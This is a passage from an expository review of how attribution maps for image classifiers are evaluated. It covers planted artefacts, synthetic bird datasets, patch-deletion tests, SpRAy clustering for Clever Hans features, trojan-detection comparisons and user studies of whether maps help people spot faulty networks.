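Coarse maps are easier for people to interpret and test, an advantage that grid tests do not measure. If a map marks a dog's head, a person can understand what that implies and test it by covering the head and running the network again. An IG map of the same photograph has 50,176 scores, and nobody could interpret or test them one by one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, argue that people think in concepts such as beaks and wings, so evaluating single pixels has little to do with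 helping people understand a network. Rao and colleagues accept that maps computed near the pixels often localise poorly and are not much help to users.

This is a good reason to present results by region, but it doesn't make a coarse map more accurate. Grad-CAM's mark on the second butterfly was easy to check but wrong. IG can also score regions, since a user can add up its pixel scores over a dog's head. As with single features, the sum need not equal the drop in output when the user covers the head.

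Superpixels are a compromise between single pixels and square cells. A segmentation program divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so the borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. Adding up IG's scores within each superpixel preserves completeness and needs no extra passes through the network. *XRAI*, the paper that introduced the accuracy information curve, ranks regions by their IG scores. LIME instead runs the network on many copies of the photograph with different superpixels missing. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its score.

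Superpixel borders depend on the colours in the image and not on the network's computations. Zhou and colleagues warn that LIME's segmentation may overlook a faint artefact that the network relies on. If the artefact occupies a small part of a large superpixel, the user sees a high score for the whole patch and may attribute it to the wrong feature. A different segmentation also gives different totals, so the choice of regions, like the baseline, is a setting to report.

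### Artefacts planted in photographs

Some researchers design images so that they know in advance which features should matter more to a network. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained networks on such images and also compared maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images. They found that some methods were more likely than others to give unimportant features high scores. Zhou and colleagues object that a planted feature may not matter at all, because a network can ignore it if the rest of the image is enough to identify the class.

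Zhou and colleagues closed this gap by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned each photograph a label at random, and added an artefact to those with a positive label. The artefacts were a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels and a watermark. A network that ignored the artefact could expect only 50 percent accuracy, so one with more than 95 percent accuracy must use it. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 passed 95 percent, and the researchers computed maps for those.

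Nearly all the attribution should fall in the area that an artefact can occupy. This applies to images without the artefact too, because the network can use its absence to predict a negative label. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom. A network can then identify a negative image from the empty top edge alone, and a test that accepts attribution only at the bottom edge would reject a correct map. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution in every place where any artefact could appear.

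None of the five methods they tested consistently put close to 100 percent of its attribution in the right areas. GradientSHAP did best, with 69 percent in areas that covered 40 percent of the image on average. A uniform map would get 40 percent. Grad-CAM, LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse on average. The researchers did not test IG itself, but GradientSHAP is closely related to it. The measure used absolute scores, so positive and negative noise could not cancel, yet GradientSHAP, a pixel-level method, still scored higher than Grad-CAM.

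GradientSHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although users most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered. The share of attribution in the right area should have risen as training went on and a network relied more on the artefact, but it rose clearly only for GradientSHAP with watermarks.

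### Birds built from parts

Hesse and colleagues built a data set of computer-drawn birds to test maps at the level of recognisable parts. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can redraw a bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch, and measure how much the class score falls. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so such birds were not new to the network. To score a pixel-level map, they added up the attribution within each part, which lets positive and negative scores cancel.

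Hesse and colleagues grouped the results under three headings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage measures whether the map marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the others. (They call it completeness, but it is unrelated to whether the scores add up.) Correctness compares the map's ranking of the parts with the effect of removing each one, and 0.5 means no relation. Contrast measures whether maps for two different species give higher scores to the parts that belong to each, and guessing would also score 0.5.

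| Network | Method | Coverage | Correctness | Contrast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | IG | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | IG | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | IG | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

IG has a clearly better mean on the ResNet and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On VGG16 the two methods are effectively tied, because retraining the same network changed the mean by up to 0.039 in the researchers' repeat runs.

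Correctness is the measure closest to faithfulness, and its results are mixed. Grad-CAM is ahead on VGG16 and the transformer, while IG is ahead on the ResNet. All the scores are modest. A score of 0 means a rank correlation of −1 and a score of 1 means a correlation of 1, so IG's 0.59 on the ResNet corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. The maps often highlighted the right parts without ranking them well.

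The choice of parts may also favour IG. Hesse and colleagues note that the parts are fairly small, which could explain why coarse methods missed some of them. A box around the whole bird would have favoured Grad-CAM. Drawn birds are also simpler than real photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic test bed for checking methods before anyone relies on them, has a similar limitation.

### One missing patch at a time

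Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applied the idea to real photographs. They divided each ImageNet image into 16 square patches, removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the class logit dropped. They then summed the attribution in each patch and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the logit drops. A correlation of 1 means that the map ranks the patches in the same order as the logit drops.

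To keep the missing patches from confusing the network, they first trained it for 30 more epochs on images, half of which lacked one patch. The patch's position was random, so it carried no information about the class. They could also use the same network for every attribution method, unlike in the remove-and-retrain test. The extra training changed a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by only 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

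The table shows results for the ResNet-50 under three tests. The top row is not a correlation, so only its ranking of the methods can be compared with the other rows.

| Test | IG, zero baseline | IG, random baseline | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches removed one after another, original network | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.537 |
| One patch missing, original network | 0.208 | 0.261 | 0.342 |
| One patch missing, prepared network | 0.196 | 0.255 | 0.236 |

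Grad-CAM is well ahead in both tests on the original network. After the network has been trained to handle missing patches, Grad-CAM's correlation falls from 0.342 to 0.236 while IG's barely changes, and IG with a baseline of random pixel values is slightly ahead. Part of Grad-CAM's lead in ordinary deletion tests therefore seems to come from how networks react to unfamiliar images.

The better result with a random baseline is surprising because the researchers filled the missing patches with zeros, which should have favoured the zero baseline.

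Taking absolute values before adding up the scores within a patch reduced the correlation from 0.196 to 0.111 for the zero baseline and from 0.255 to 0.125 for the random one, so the signs of the scores evidently carry information that their sizes alone do not. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image cut the correlation to 0.049.

Even the best of these correlations is low, and smaller patches made the task harder. With 64 patches of about 28 by 28 pixels, slightly smaller than a Grad-CAM cell, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. One likely reason is that removing such a small patch barely changes the logit, because the rest of the photograph contains similar evidence. With only 4 patches, the scores rose, and coarse methods did slightly better relative to the others. The overall ranking of the methods changed little.

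Part of the difficulty comes from the networks. Hesse and colleagues found that the scores fell as ResNets became deeper and that removing batch normalisation and biases raised them. The highest score, 0.797, came from BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and combines the results, so one number per patch describes it well. In an ordinary ResNet, the effect of a patch depends on what the other patches contain, which 16 separate scores can't fully express.

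## Studies of practical use

Most tests of attribution maps cover one image at a time. Someone with 50,000 photographs usually has a question about the network as a whole, such as whether it relies on a watermark, and can't look at 50,000 Integrated Gradients (IG) maps to answer it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to summarise maps. They have also planted faults in networks to see whether maps reveal the faults, and asked people to judge networks while viewing the maps.

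### Averaging maps

The simplest summary is an average map, which gives each pixel position its mean score over all the images. It works badly when the objects are in different places in different images. Suppose every map has a score of 1 in a region covering 5 percent of the image and 0 elsewhere. If the region is equally likely to be anywhere, the average is about 0.05 at every position.

Suppose the network recognises a fifth of the images by a watermark in the bottom left corner and the rest by the object. The average score is then about 0.24 in that corner and 0.04 elsewhere. Averaging therefore hides evidence that moves from image to image, while evidence that stays in one place remains visible. With IG, positive scores from one image can also cancel negative scores from another.

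Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, show both effects on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics of small image features in several regions of a picture. The neural network's average maps for boats and horses highlight patches near the centre, which mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects. The Fisher vector classifier's average map for boats highlights the bottom of the picture, where the water is. Its map for horses highlights the bottom and the bottom left corner, where many of the photographs have a copyright tag.

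Rao and colleagues could average their maps because each photograph has a fixed position in their artificial grids, so the correct region is the same in every map. Ordinary photographs have no such fixed layout. The researchers sorted the maps by localisation score and averaged them in groups. They made the groups for the best and worst maps smaller than the rest because the methods behaved consistently on most images but quite differently at the extremes, which a single average would have hidden.

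### Grouping similar maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which summarizes the maps of one class by sorting them into groups of similar maps instead of reducing them to one average.

The method first computes a map for every image, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rather than IG. LRP starts with the class score and works back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. The method then shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the scores in each cell.

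Next comes spectral clustering. The program links each map to the few maps that are most similar to it. Let W be the matrix of links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Suppose there are five maps, with the first three all linked to each other and the last two linked to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them. Adding one link between these two groups changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.5, 2.3, 3 and 4.2. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.5 to 2.3 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes classes of different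 sizes comparable. A person then inspects the groups in any class with a large jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs formed four groups. The maps in one group marked the horse and rider, and those in another marked the hurdles of a show-jumping course. The maps in the other two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, marked the copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs have this tag.

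To confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Adding the tag to a photograph of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed this reliance, because the test photographs have the same tags. The classifier's average precision for horses was 80 percent, against 82 percent for the neural network, which hardly reacted to the tag. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal it either, because they were grouped by scene and colour.

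The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps, so the horse result only confirmed that SpRAy could find it. Their new finding was that the neural network had learned to use the padding around photographs as evidence for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded other photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Nobody had suspected the fault, and an inspection of maps from all 20 classes had not revealed it. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

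Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, so their results don't show whether IG would have worked as well. IG also gives signed pixel scores that a program can add up within cells, and some of its noise would cancel in the sum. But if the filling had been black, IG with a black baseline would have missed it in every image, so no clustering could have found it.

Shrinking the maps loses the fine detail of pixel-level attribution. The researchers got similar results with 20 by 20 maps, which have 400 values, and 5 by 5 maps, which are coarser than a typical Grad-CAM map. Low resolution was evidently enough to notice that many maps share a bright corner, but recognising the corner as a copyright tag required looking at the photographs and the full-sized maps. Shrinking the maps also doesn't reduce the number of passes through the network.

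### The whole of ImageNet

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended SpRAy to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with LRP. Comparing the eigenvalues of so many classes by eye would take too long, so they gave each class a separability score, which is high when the groups of maps lie far apart compared with the spread within each group.

Examining the high-scoring classes revealed several features that a VGG-16 network used for the wrong reasons. Some photographs of garbage trucks shared a watermark, and photographs of cartons had two different ones. One group of maps for "stole", a kind of shawl, marked the heads of shop mannequins. Many of the "laptop" images were near copies of a single computer drawing with different patterns on the lid.

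The researchers then checked the ranking by hand, looking for suspect features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score strongly predicted a suspect feature. In the other two sets, the score predicted suspect features little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained them. The ranking is therefore a good guide to which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out suspect features. The check also depended on the researchers' judgement of which features were suspect.

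A high score doesn't prove a fault either. Anders and colleagues repeated the analysis with attributions to hidden layers, and the groups for "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct groups there contained good photographs of swimming trunks. The third, in which every picture showed a man's bare upper body, was the first to suggest a fault. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the groups separated best in the pixel-level maps, so neither kind of map was better for every class.

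Anders and colleagues tested the maps on networks with known faults and found both misses and false leads. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the images of one digit. The maps of coloured and white digits separated clearly for six of the ten. The network with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its maps showed no sign of the problem. For the digit 1, the maps separated clearly although the colour confused the network comparatively little. The researchers used the detail in pixel-level maps by keeping the scores for red, green and blue separate, which isn't possible with Grad-CAM because its maps have one value per cell.

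### Planted faults

Using maps to find a fault in an existing network doesn't show how many other faults they missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore created networks with known faults and tested IG and more than a dozen other methods on them (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). They distinguished faults in the training data, the network's weights and the images it receives after training.

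The researchers planted a fault in the training data by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network was right 97 percent of the time when shown only the backgrounds, so a correct map should mark the background. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked the whole background and none of the animal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. IG scored 0.70, the highest of all the methods.

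Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of a tenth of the training images and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one the wrong label. The two maps looked alike for every method, with SSIM values between 0.73 and 0.99. Both maps may still be correct, because a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" could rely on the same pixels as a network that labels it correctly.

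Maps also failed to reveal that a network was being used on the wrong kind of image. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing, its IG maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.69. The rank correlation was −0.003, so the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in essentially unrelated orders. As in the randomisation experiments, a viewer sees the outline of a shirt whatever the network has learned.

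### Faults that nobody mentioned

People who test whether a model relies on a background or a tag already suspect that it does. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

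They first tested whether each network had learned the planted signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to the signal's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85 percent of the images switched to that class and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

The next table shows how closely IG maps of images with the tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The values are again SSIM scores.

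| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

IG marks the tag whether or not the network relies on it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the network was faulty. For the dogs, the difference of 0.02 is within the margin of error. IG's input multiplier can't fully explain the false alarms, because the plain gradient has no multiplier and gave similar ones, with scores of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.76 for the normal networks. These results also weaken the earlier finding about sky and bamboo, since a high score on a faulty network means little unless a normal network scores lower on the same images.

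A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from normal and faulty networks. They reasoned that if the maps looked alike, a user couldn't detect the fault from them. For IG the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which they classify as weak, so the maps did differ, but they still conclude that the methods fail when the signal is unknown.

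The conclusion is reasonable, though the similarity score alone doesn't establish it. Two normal networks trained separately might also give maps that differ this much. A user normally has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with. No difference between maps can identify a tag that isn't in the picture.

All the methods failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew where to look. A blur has no outline of its own, so a viewer who saw attribution on the background would probably not guess that the blur was the reason.

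When a user already suspects that a network relies on a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps of images that contain the signal, for the class it is supposed to indicate. But they checked the networks more directly, by adding the tag to images and counting how many predictions changed. This check needs no attribution map and doesn't flag a network merely because a tag is visible.

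*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the signal is unknown. According to its title, some of them may be effective, which still allows for a poor result from any particular method, including IG.

The success of SpRAy on the aeroplanes is also consistent with these results. Many of the photographs the researchers analysed contained the blue filling, and clustering grouped their maps. Someone who inspects a few images without the planted tag would see no such pattern. A large image set helps here, because an artefact that affects 2 percent of 50,000 images appears in 1,000 maps.

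### A comparison with an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. They pasted 64-by-64-pixel pictures into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels of those images. After training, the network classified photographs with a smiley face anywhere in them as "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time.

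They then tested 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on an easy version of the task. Each method produced maps for 100 images that contained a trigger, and they measured the correlation between the scores and a mask that was 1 at every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which does not use the network.

Only occlusion, which like feature ablation covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it modestly on average. IG and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did not beat it on average. The results were for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19.

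This is a poor result for IG, but the measure penalizes fine-grained maps, as the grid tests did. The trigger covers 8 percent of a 224 by 224 image. Suppose a map's scores are zero outside the trigger and independent inside it, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its correlation with the solid mask would be only about 0.1. Averaging the scores within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels first, with the trigger lined up with the blocks, would raise the correlation to about 0.84. Occlusion gives smooth maps, and the plain gradient usually appears as absolute values, which can't cancel, so both may have scored higher.

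Casper and colleagues raise a more basic objection to every attribution method. A map can only explain an image that the user already has. To compute a useful map, a user would need photographs of smiley faces labelled "bullfrog", and could notice the wrong answers in those photographs without a map. The researchers therefore recommend tools that generate images to trigger a given answer. Seven such tools did better at revealing the trojans, without access to any images that contained a trigger, though they too left much room for improvement.

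### What people do with the maps

A map is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a network had predicted, and maps from one of three methods. They then rated the network's readiness for sale from 1 (definitely not ready) to 5 (definitely ready).

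One of the networks had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the participants could learn little about this association from the predictions and had to rely on the maps.

| Maps shown | Normal network, mean rating | Network that relies on backgrounds, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
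| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants with IG maps rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, they rated it 1.5 to 1.8 points lower. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who use attribution maps fail to identify defective networks, but these ratings support that conclusion much better for IG than for the other two methods.

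For all three methods, most participants reported that the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With IG, however, they also gave the normal network a low rating. IG's speckled maps may have looked unconvincing regardless of what the network had learned.

For the other faults, participants mostly ignored the maps. They rejected a network trained on random labels because it named the wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to tasks where people can't recognise a wrong answer themselves.

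The automatic scores did not predict which maps would help participants. On the birds and dogs, IG maps were the most similar to the ideal background map, scoring 0.70 against 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.62 for the plain gradient, but participants were worst at spotting the background fault with IG maps. This comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only three methods and the automatic scores come from a different network and different photographs.

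In a larger study, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether a warning helps. They recruited 200 people and told one of two groups which spurious signals a network might have learned. The study used SmoothGrad, not IG. Without any explanation, the median rating of the faulty networks was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both groups, which is only the middle of the scale. The maps therefore made people more doubtful, but the warning did not change the median.

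People rejected the faulty networks only when they were given both a warning and TCAV, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. TCAV worked only for visible signals and for people who already knew which concept to test.

How much maps help also depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios and found that each attribution method's usefulness varied widely from one scenario to another. They recommend developing other kinds of explanation to complement attribution maps, rather than only raising the maps' scores on existing measures.

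Other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues describe in the 2022 paper are no more encouraging. In one, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. In a large study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Better attribution scores might not be enough to change this, since people in an experiment with linear models of house prices found it hard to spot the models' mistakes even when they had the exact coefficients.
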